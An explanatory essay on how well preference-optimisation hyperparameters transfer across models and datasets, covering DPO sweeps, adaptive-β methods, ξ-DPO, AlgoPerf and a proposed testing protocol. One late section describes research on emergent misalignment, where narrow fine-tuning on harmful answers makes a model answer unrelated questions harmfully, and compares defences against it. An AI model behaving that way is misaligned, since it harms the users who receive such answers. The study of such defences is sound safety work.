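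Comparing DPO losses across values of β can favour a run that is no better, because β is part of the loss. Suppose two runs produce identical models, and on some pair the log-ratio of the preferred answer exceeds that of the rejected answer by 50. The loss on that pair is 0.13 with a β of 0.04 and 0.47 with a β of 0.01.

The losses were still unreliable when the researchers compared only runs with the same β. The correlation between low loss and the overall score then ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B. They also tried the share of training pairs that the model ranks correctly, which does not depend directly on β. This share correlated almost perfectly with the overall score at 0.6B and 1.7B, but at the larger sizes the correlations were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11.

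A more basic problem is that the DPO loss measures how the model ranks two existing answers, while a benchmark tests the answers the model writes. The loss can fall while both answers become less likely, and it doesn't measure what the model will write instead. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows with constructed examples that one model can have a lower DPO loss than another but a lower win rate.

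In a preliminary experiment, Mahadik and colleagues searched directly for the lowest validation loss at each model size. The runs with the lowest loss had less regret than in the main sweep, averaging 0.16 on static benchmarks and 0.39 on chat. The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, because the SFT procedure and search ranges differed. A wide range may also have included very bad runs, which make the regret of every other run smaller.

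### Chat and static benchmarks

Choosing configurations by benchmark score avoids these problems with the loss, but the best configuration still depends on the benchmark. The table shows the best configuration in each full sweep on Dolci, with learning rates in units of 10⁻⁶.

| Model | Best on chat (learning rate, β) | Best on static (learning rate, β) | Best on all eleven (learning rate, β) |
|---|---|---|---|
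| 0.6B | 8, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 4, 0.01 |
| 1.7B | 4, 0.02 | 8, 0.01 | 8, 0.01 |
| 4B | 0.4, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 |
| 8B | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 1, 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.02 | 0.4, 0.01 |

At 8B and 14B, the best learning rate for static benchmarks was ten times the best one for chat. Seven of the eleven benchmarks are static. When the researchers gave static and chat benchmarks equal weight as groups, the best overall learning rate fell by half at 4B and by more than half at 8B.

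This matters for every summary of a sweep that requires sorting the runs. In the preliminary search at 4B, 19 runs have complete results. The run with the lowest validation loss ranked first on static benchmarks, fifth on all benchmarks together and 16th on chat. Fifth place makes it the 75th-percentile run, because it beat 14 of the other 18 and the next run down beat only 13. The same model could therefore represent DPO at its best, DPO after moderately successful tuning, or one of DPO's worst runs. When a paper reports a 75th-percentile run, readers need to know which metric was used to rank the runs.

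The chat benchmarks agreed with one another much better than the static ones did. The average correlation between two chat rankings was 0.47 to 0.84, depending on model size, and between two static rankings it was −0.10 to 0.27. The static correlations had a standard deviation of 0.37 to 0.64, which is more than noise alone would explain, since unrelated rankings in sweeps of this size would give about 0.24 to 0.33. Some pairs of static benchmarks agreed strongly and others strongly disagreed, so a configuration that helps one ability may well harm another.

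Mahadik and colleagues recommend tuning for conversation with several chat benchmarks, then checking static benchmarks for losses. That is sensible, but chat benchmarks could agree without measuring quality, because they all rely on judge models that may share biases. On Llama 3.1 8B, three chat benchmarks agreed closely, while AlpacaEval 2 correlated negatively with all of them. The researchers suggest this may be due to its unusual format, in which the judge answers with a single token. But AlpacaEval 2 is also the only one of the four whose reported score corrects for answer length, so the other three might agree partly because they reward long answers.

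The two judges ranked configurations similarly from 1.7B upwards, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. Their agreement with people is less certain. Lushtaku and colleagues compared Gemma 4 31B with human votes on individual pairs of answers and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they relabelled 200 examples themselves, they reached only 0.2, so much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in taste. Averages over many prompts can still be useful, but two judges that agree may both give high scores to answers that users do not prefer.

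### What partial runs recover

A user who can't rely on a copied configuration can start several runs with different configurations and stop most of them early. After 600 updates, about 30% of a full run, the ranking of configurations on all eleven benchmarks correlated with the final ranking at 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. At 4B, the configuration that led after 600 updates also finished best, so its regret was 0, compared with 1.00 for the configuration copied from 1.7B.

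At 4B, training all 18 configurations to that point and finishing only the leader would take about as much compute as six full runs. The published totals suggest that evaluating a checkpoint took nearly four GPU-hours. This adds about an eighth to the compute for a partial run at 4B, but more than half at 0.6B, where training takes much less.

The comparison with transfer favours partial runs in one respect. The early and final scores come from the same run with the same seed, so a run that is lucky early may still be lucky at the end, whereas a copied configuration has to succeed in a new run. Measuring how much of the early ranking reflects the configuration itself would require retraining with other seeds.

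The early scores also come from the start of full-length runs, when the learning rate was still high after 600 updates. Anyone who copies this approach should set the learning-rate schedule for the full run and stop partway. A complete short run would lower the learning rate much sooner and might rank the configurations differently.

No single stopping point worked everywhere. For the 1.7B model on UltraFeedback, the correlation between the intermediate and final chat rankings was 0.08 after 96 updates and 0.72 after 144. Keeping several promising runs is safer than picking one winner at the first check.

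### What adaptive search recovers

Mahadik and colleagues compared random search with four adaptive algorithms, two of which stop weak runs early. They simulated the searches over continuous ranges of learning rate and β, predicting the scores with four statistical models fitted to their runs.

With enough compute for about 16 full runs, one algorithm beat random search under all four statistical models. This was conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which predicts a range of likely scores for each untried configuration. On the chat average, its final choices scored 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations per benchmark higher than random search's. Random search itself reached 0.95 to 1.22, so most of the improvement over an average configuration came from trying enough configurations.

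The gains varied with model size. In the Gaussian-process simulations for 14B, the two algorithms that stop weak runs early gained 0.24 and 0.29. At 1.7B, no algorithm gained more than 0.02. At the much smaller budget of two full runs, discussed earlier, adaptive search had no detectable advantage.

These simulations are based on only 10 to 18 measured configurations per size, and the fitted models never predict outside the measured range. They are better evidence about the relative speed of the algorithms than about the scores a user would reach.

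### Copied configurations in comparisons of methods

Developers often start from someone else's settings. *OLMo* (2024) reports that the first OLMo model used a DPO learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a β of 0.1, both copied from an earlier recipe. The developers ran a sweep for its successor, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the new model needed significantly higher learning rates than the recipe for Llama 3.1.

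Neither the best run nor a curve based on random draws shows how well a configuration copied from another dataset or model size will perform. A copied configuration may do worse than a random one. In any set of nine, one configuration has a regret of 0 and the others have at most 1, so a random draw has an average regret of at most 0.89. Five of the ten transfers between datasets in the table above had a higher regret than that. Transfer between sizes looks better. Of the seven regrets that Mahadik and colleagues discuss individually, five were below 0.30, and the other two were 0.78 and 1.00. The nine configurations were also fairly sensible choices, so drawing one of them at random is better informed than guessing over a wide range.

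For someone choosing between methods, the loss in points matters more than the regret. Copying the worst configuration would lower the score by 30 points with method A but only 8 with method B. Researchers could measure this by tuning each method on one model, copying the best settings to another and reporting the raw scores there. A method with a slightly lower peak score might then be the better choice for users who copy settings.

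The regrets could change with a wider grid. On Dolci, the best overall configuration at every size had a β of 0.01, the lowest value tested. Gorbatovski et al. and Pan et al. found good DPO runs at lower values, 0.003 and 0.005. On UltraFeedback, the best configurations all had the highest learning rate in the grid, and four of the five also had the highest β. The true optima for the two datasets may therefore be even further apart than they appear in the table.

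Mahadik and colleagues tested only DPO, so their results can't be used to rank it against other methods. Settings for SimPO or ORPO might transfer better, or equally badly. The UltraFeedback part of the study took 961 GPU-hours for 45 runs, including evaluation, so a similar test of one more method would take about a twelfth of the whole project's compute.

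## Methods that claim to need less tuning, and how to test the claim

Because DPO configurations often transfer badly to new models and datasets, several researchers have tried to reduce the number of settings a user must choose. Some methods adjust β automatically during training, and others use a loss that has no β. All of them still have a learning rate, because it belongs to the optimiser and not to the loss. A high benchmark score shows that such a method can work well, but not that it needs less tuning. Testing whether it needs less tuning requires varying the remaining settings, or fixing them in advance and using them on new models and data.

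### Adjusting β for each batch or pair

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) first tested how the best β depends on the data. They trained Pythia models with DPO on two versions of HH-RLHF. In the original version, which they call low-gap, the answers in each pair are similar in quality. For the high-gap version, they replaced each rejected answer with one from an SFT model. On the low-gap data, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33%. On the high-gap data, the same change raised it from 7% to 31%, according to figures that Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *ξ-DPO*.

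β-DPO therefore changes β with every batch, the group of pairs used for one update:

$$
\beta_{\text{batch}}=\big[1+\alpha(\bar M-M_0)\big]\,\beta_0
$$

Here M̄ is the batch's average reward gap, which is β₀ times the average of s(y_w) − s(y_l). M₀ is a running average of that gap over earlier batches, and α, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly β responds. Suppose β₀ is 0.1, α is 0.5 and M₀ is 0.5. A batch with an average gap of 1.0 then gets a β of 0.125, and one with an average gap of zero gets 0.075. Wu and colleagues also filter out pairs with extreme gaps, which may be mislabelled or uninformative.

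Because M₀ is a running average, the formula does not correct a badly chosen β₀. On a dataset where most pairs have a large gap, M₀ soon becomes large too, and β returns to about β₀. The formula adjusts β for differences between batches but not for differences between datasets, even though the first experiment suggested that a high-gap dataset needs a higher β than a low-gap one.

β may also change little between batches. Wu and colleagues used batches of 64 in their experiments on data quality. If the gaps of individual pairs had a standard deviation of 1, the average of 64 independent pairs would have one of only 0.125. Even with α at its maximum of 1, β would then usually stay within about 13% of β₀. Wu and colleagues report improvements of more than 10% on three sizes of Pythia, but some of that may come from the filtering. The method also adds settings, since the user must choose β₀,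 α and the speed of the running average.

Wu and colleagues decided against a separate β for each pair because it could make training unstable. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes ε-DPO, which uses a separate β for each pair but sets it by a different rule. The method estimates how the log-likelihood ratio between the preferred and rejected answers would change if β were slightly higher or lower. If the ratio moves steadily in one direction, the method adjusts β for that pair.

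This estimate needs no extra training. In the solution DPO is derived from, the difference between the trained and reference models' log-probabilities is proportional to 1/β, apart from a normalizing term. Reducing β by a tenth therefore means scaling that difference up by about 11%, which ε-DPO can do with outputs that DPO has already calculated. The user still has to choose a starting β and a perturbation size.

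*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* reports better chatbot scores than existing methods. It also reports a better trade-off between quality and KL divergence than lowering the KL penalty without adapting it to each pair. Neither result measures how sensitive the method is to its hyperparameters. To measure this, a researcher would vary the starting β and the perturbation size, then compare the spread of scores with DPO's over the same range of β.

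Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, criticise adaptive methods of this kind for adding control logic and training overhead. Their method, RMiPO, adapts SimPO's γ to each pair, using a measure of how much more probable the prompt makes each answer. The user sets a minimum and a maximum instead of one γ, and still sets β. Whether this is easier to tune depends on how much scores change with these three numbers, so counting hyperparameters isn't enough to tell.

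### A loss with no settings of its own

*SimPER* (2025) goes further and removes β, γ and the reference model. Its loss uses the inverse perplexity of an answer, which is the same geometric-mean probability per token, p(y), that appears in the ORPO loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}}=-p(y_w)+p(y_l)
$$

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 in the preferred answer and 0.25 in the rejected one, the loss is −0.25. The gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of the average log-probability, so the loss pushes the rejected answer down with a weight of 0.25. This weight falls to 0.05 once the answer's probability per token has fallen to 0.05, and there is no β to control when the push fades.

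However, a loss without β might still benefit from one. SimPER could be given a β by raising each p(y) to the power β, and the published version is the case where β equals 1. The original ASFT also lacked a β, and when Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, its win rate on summaries rose by 43 points. SimPER's built-in value may be better than ASFT's was, but only results on varied models and datasets can show that.

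*SimPER* reports strong performance and compares its training curves with those of SimPO under several settings. Fan and colleagues later used SimPER to train Mistral-Instruct and got a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of 24.3, which they describe as poor. Their own method scored 33.2 and SimPO scored 30.2. But tuned DPO scored 20.3 in their comparison, so SimPER beat it without any search over loss hyperparameters. Meng and colleagues had reported 26.8 for DPO on this model, which would put SimPER behind. The two DPO scores differ from each other by more than SimPER's score differs from either, so these results don't show whether SimPER or DPO is better.

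The rerun also used a single learning rate, 6e-7, which Fan and colleagues took from AlphaDPO, a variant of SimPO with an adaptive margin. Removing the method's own hyperparameters leaves only the learning rate to tune, so a full curve over learning rates would be easy to publish.

### Setting a margin from the data

ξ-DPO replaces SimPO's β and γ with one number, ξ (xi). Let a_w and a_l be the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected answers. The method divides their difference by the size of their sum:

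$$
m=\frac{a_w-a_l}{\lvert a_w+a_l\rvert},\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\xi\text{-DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{LeakyReLU}(\xi-m)^2\Big]
$$

Multiplying both averages by β would not change m, because β cancels. Log-probabilities are never positive, which keeps m between −1 and 1. For averages of −0.8 and −1.2, m is 0.4/2.0, or 0.2. With a target ξ of 0.35, the loss on this pair is (0.35 − 0.2)², or 0.0225. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, so pairs that have already passed the target hardly affect training.

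Before training, the user calculates m for every pair with the starting model and sets ξ to a quantile of those values. This takes one pass over the data and no training runs. Fan and colleagues recommend the 95th percentile for low-gap data, labelled by a strong reward model, and the 99.9th for high-gap data, labelled by a weaker one.

They tested several quantiles on one dataset of each type. The scores below are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

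| Model and type of data | 90th | 92nd | 95th | 97th | 98th | 99.9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, low gap | 56.4 | 57.2 | **57.5** | – | – | 19.2 |
| Mistral, high gap | – | – | 29.3 | 32.4 | 32.9 | **33.2** |

If the user has classified the data correctly, the score changes by about one point within the recommended ranges. Using the high-gap quantile on low-gap data lowers the Llama model's score by 38 points, to below the 24.0 it scored before preference training, and Fan and colleagues saw repetitive answers. The method is therefore very sensitive to how the user classifies the data.

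A user cannot tell a dataset's type from the gaps alone. The two Llama 3 datasets are of different types, but their 95th percentiles of m are 0.33 and 0.35, and their 99th are 0.60 and 0.64. The rule still gives a ξ of 0.90 for the first and 0.35 for the second. Fan and colleagues infer the type from the strength of the reward model that labelled the pairs, so a user with labels from people, or from an unfamiliar reward model, may have to try both quantiles. That takes two runs, which is far fewer than a full SimPO grid.

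ξ-DPO had a higher length-corrected score than SimPO in all four of the main settings, by 1.9 to 3.3 points. Fan and colleagues did not search its learning rate, but they did not use one value for all models either. They copied 6e-7 for Mistral, 1e-6 for Llama 3 and 8e-7 for Gemma 2 from AlphaDPO, so the method inherited tuning that other researchers had done. For the baselines they list the search ranges, including 24 pairs of β and γ for SimPO, but give only one score per method. Readers can compare ξ-DPO with SimPO's peak but not with the rest of its sweep.

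Their test of SimPO's sensitivity is hard to compare with the test of ξ because it varied the hyperparameter by much larger factors. On low-gap data with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, SimPO's win rate was 49.5% with a γ of 1, 46.9% with 3 and 3.2% with 6, but 6 is almost four times the highest γ Meng and colleagues searched. Tripling γ from 1 to 3 lowered the win rate by 2.6 points. On the low-gap Llama data, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile raised ξ from 0.25 to 0.35, a factor of only 1.4, and changed the score by 1.1 points.

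In an experiment closer to what users do, Fan and colleagues trained a model on a new task, writing database queries, without retuning either method. They set ξ by the 95th-percentile rule, left SimPO at its original settings, and used a learning rate copied from Mistral for both. ξ-DPO answered 69.0% of test questions correctly and SimPO 68.7%, compared with 51.0% before preference training. SimPO thus did about as well as ξ-DPO, which is meant to be easier to tune.

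### One configuration for nine workloads

AlgoPerf, a benchmark of general training algorithms, directly tests whether one configuration works on many tasks. Its nine workloads, which include image classification, speech recognition, translation and language modelling, each have a fixed model, dataset and target score. In the self-tuning track, each algorithm must use the same configuration for all nine, except for the batch size. An algorithm may adjust its own settings during training, but any time it spends trying alternatives counts towards its result.

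Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring and latest results in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*. They measure how long each algorithm takes to reach the target on each workload. For each algorithm, they calculate the share of workloads it finished within τ times the fastest algorithm's time, for a range of values of τ. The score is the area under the curve of this share plotted against τ, scaled so that an algorithm that is fastest on every workload gets 1.

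Suppose an algorithm is the fastest on one of three workloads, takes 1.4 times as long as the fastest algorithm on another, and never reaches the target on the third. Its share is one third for τ below 1.4 and two thirds above it. If the curve runs from 1 to 4, the score is 0.62. An algorithm that misses a target gets zero for that workload, however close it came.

Of 13 submissions, a version of Schedule-Free AdamW came first with a score of 0.57, after reaching six of the nine targets. No submission reached the target for ResNet, an image classifier, so none reached all nine. The second-place submission was nominally AdEMAMix, but its settings made it behave almost exactly like AdamW. The ranking also depends on how hard the targets are. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made them 10% easier, another version of AdEMAMix rose from twelfth to second.

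To study sensitivity, they ran 100 configurations of each of four algorithms on all nine workloads. A run's score was the time budget divided by the time it took to reach the target, so 2 means it needed half the budget. For runs that had not reached the target, they extrapolated the learning curve to at most twice the budget. They then compared two averages. The first uses the single configuration with the best average over all workloads, and the second uses the best configuration for each workload separately. Their ratio is the retention rate:

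$$
R=\frac{\max_c \frac{1}{9}\sum_w S_w(c)}{\frac{1}{9}\sum_w \max_c S_w(c)}
$$

| Algorithm | One configuration for all | Best for each workload | Retention | Configurations that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | **0.989** | 1.509 | **65.5%** | 70% |
| DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% | **1%** |
| Muon | 0.927 | **1.973** | 47.0% | 71% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% | 85% |

A configuration failed if its average score was 0.20 or less. DiLoCo almost never failed, and it had the highest expected best score with up to five random tries. NAdamW and Muon overtook it with more tries, so the ranking again depends on the size of the search. Yet DiLoCo's submitted configuration reached only two targets and came last of the 13 on the leaderboard.

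The failure rates reflect the search ranges as much as the algorithms, which helps explain why DiLoCo's rate is low. Its highest learning rate was only 3.3 times its lowest, compared with 500 times for NAdamW, 1,000 for Muon and 10,000 for AdEMAMix.

Retention uses only the best configurations, so it depends less on the bad ones, but it can mislead in another way. Muon retained less than DiLoCo, yet its single configuration scored higher because Muon started from a higher score. Using the difference between the two averages instead of their ratio changes the order at the top, with DiLoCo losing the least (0.49) and NAdamW losing 0.52. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) makes a similar comparison between tuning for each environment and using one setting for all.

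Both averages also come from the workloads used to select the configurations, so they overstate what a user would get on a tenth workload. Choosing the configuration on eight workloads and scoring it on the ninth would correct this without new training. The correction could be large, since the best NAdamW learning rates for two speech-recognition models trained on the same dataset barely overlapped.

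### Insensitive because it does nothing

A training method that leaves the model unchanged gives the same result at every setting and has a retention rate of 100%. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested a method that comes close to this. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

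Two of the defences add a penalty weighted by λ to the training loss. One penalises KL divergence from the original model. The other, LDIFS, penalises the squared distance between the internal activations of the original and fine-tuned models. Kaczér and colleagues varied λ by a factor of 100 for both defences on a 7-billion-parameter model. They measured harmful answers to general questions, which a defence should reduce. They also measured harmful answers to questions in the domain of the fine-tuning data, to show whether the model can still learn from that data. The table averages their results over four datasets, with one run for each setting.

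| λ | LDIFS: general (%) | LDIFS: trained domain (%) | KL penalty: general (%) | KL penalty: trained domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 19.5 | 36.0 | 14.9 | 36.2 |
| 0.03 | 19.1 | 36.0 | 10.7 | 34.4 |
| 0.1 | 19.9 | 36.0 | 1.7 | 19.3 |
| 0.3 | 18.6 | 36.4 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| 1.0 | 18.8 | 36.0 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

With LDIFS, the rate of general misalignment varies by less than 1.5 points and stays close to the rate without a defence. Kaczér and colleagues conclude that LDIFS has almost no effect on emergent misalignment. The KL penalty does reduce misalignment, so its results are much more sensitive to λ. At λ = 0.1, it removes about 90% of the general misalignment but also nearly halves what the model learns in the trained domain, so a user has to tune λ to balance the two.

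LDIFS might have an effect at a λ of 10 or 100, since the two penalties are on different scales. A flat curve can mean that every value in the range works or that every value is too small to matter. Comparing the scores with an untreated model's shows which is true. Among preference methods, LN-DPO's stability was an advantage because its 75th-percentile run also beat DPO's.

### A test for preference methods

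A test of preference methods could combine AlgoPerf's single configuration with the comparison to an untreated model:

1. Sweep every method on a few development models and datasets, and choose the configuration with the best average score. This includes the learning rate.
2. Fix that configuration and train with it on models and datasets that played no part in the choice, using several seeds.
3. Tune each method separately on the new models and datasets to find its peak there.
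4. Report the raw scores of the SFT model, the carried configuration and the tuned peak.

Researchers can avoid the dispute over which library's default should represent SimPO by choosing every method's configuration in the same way. An adaptive method can use a rule instead of a fixed value if the researchers write the rule down beforehand and count any extra runs it needs.

The invented results below show why all three scores are needed. The last column is the share of the tuned gain over the SFT model that the carried configuration keeps.

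| Method | SFT model | Carried configuration | Tuned peak | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20 | 26 | **40** | 30% |
| D | 20 | **34** | 36 | 88% |
| E | 20 | 21 | 21 | **100%** |

E keeps all of its gain, but the gain is only one point. C is best for a developer who will tune again for every model, and D for one who will copy the settings. The percentage of the gain kept is unreliable for a method like E, because a little noise in either score could change it completely. The peak score is also partly luck, which makes the carried configuration look worse than it is, so the researchers should retrain and rescore the peak configuration before comparing the two.

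For DPO, most of the necessary runs already exist in the grids that Mahadik and colleagues trained on two datasets. Anyone with the full scores could choose the configuration with the best average on one dataset and look up how it did on the other, with no new training. Leaving out a whole dataset would be better than leaving out a single model, because models trained on the same data may favour similar settings. Testing SimPO, SimPER or ξ-DPO this way would require a comparable set of runs for each. ξ-DPO could keep its quantile rule, but it would need one learning rate, or a rule for choosing it, instead of the three values it inherited.
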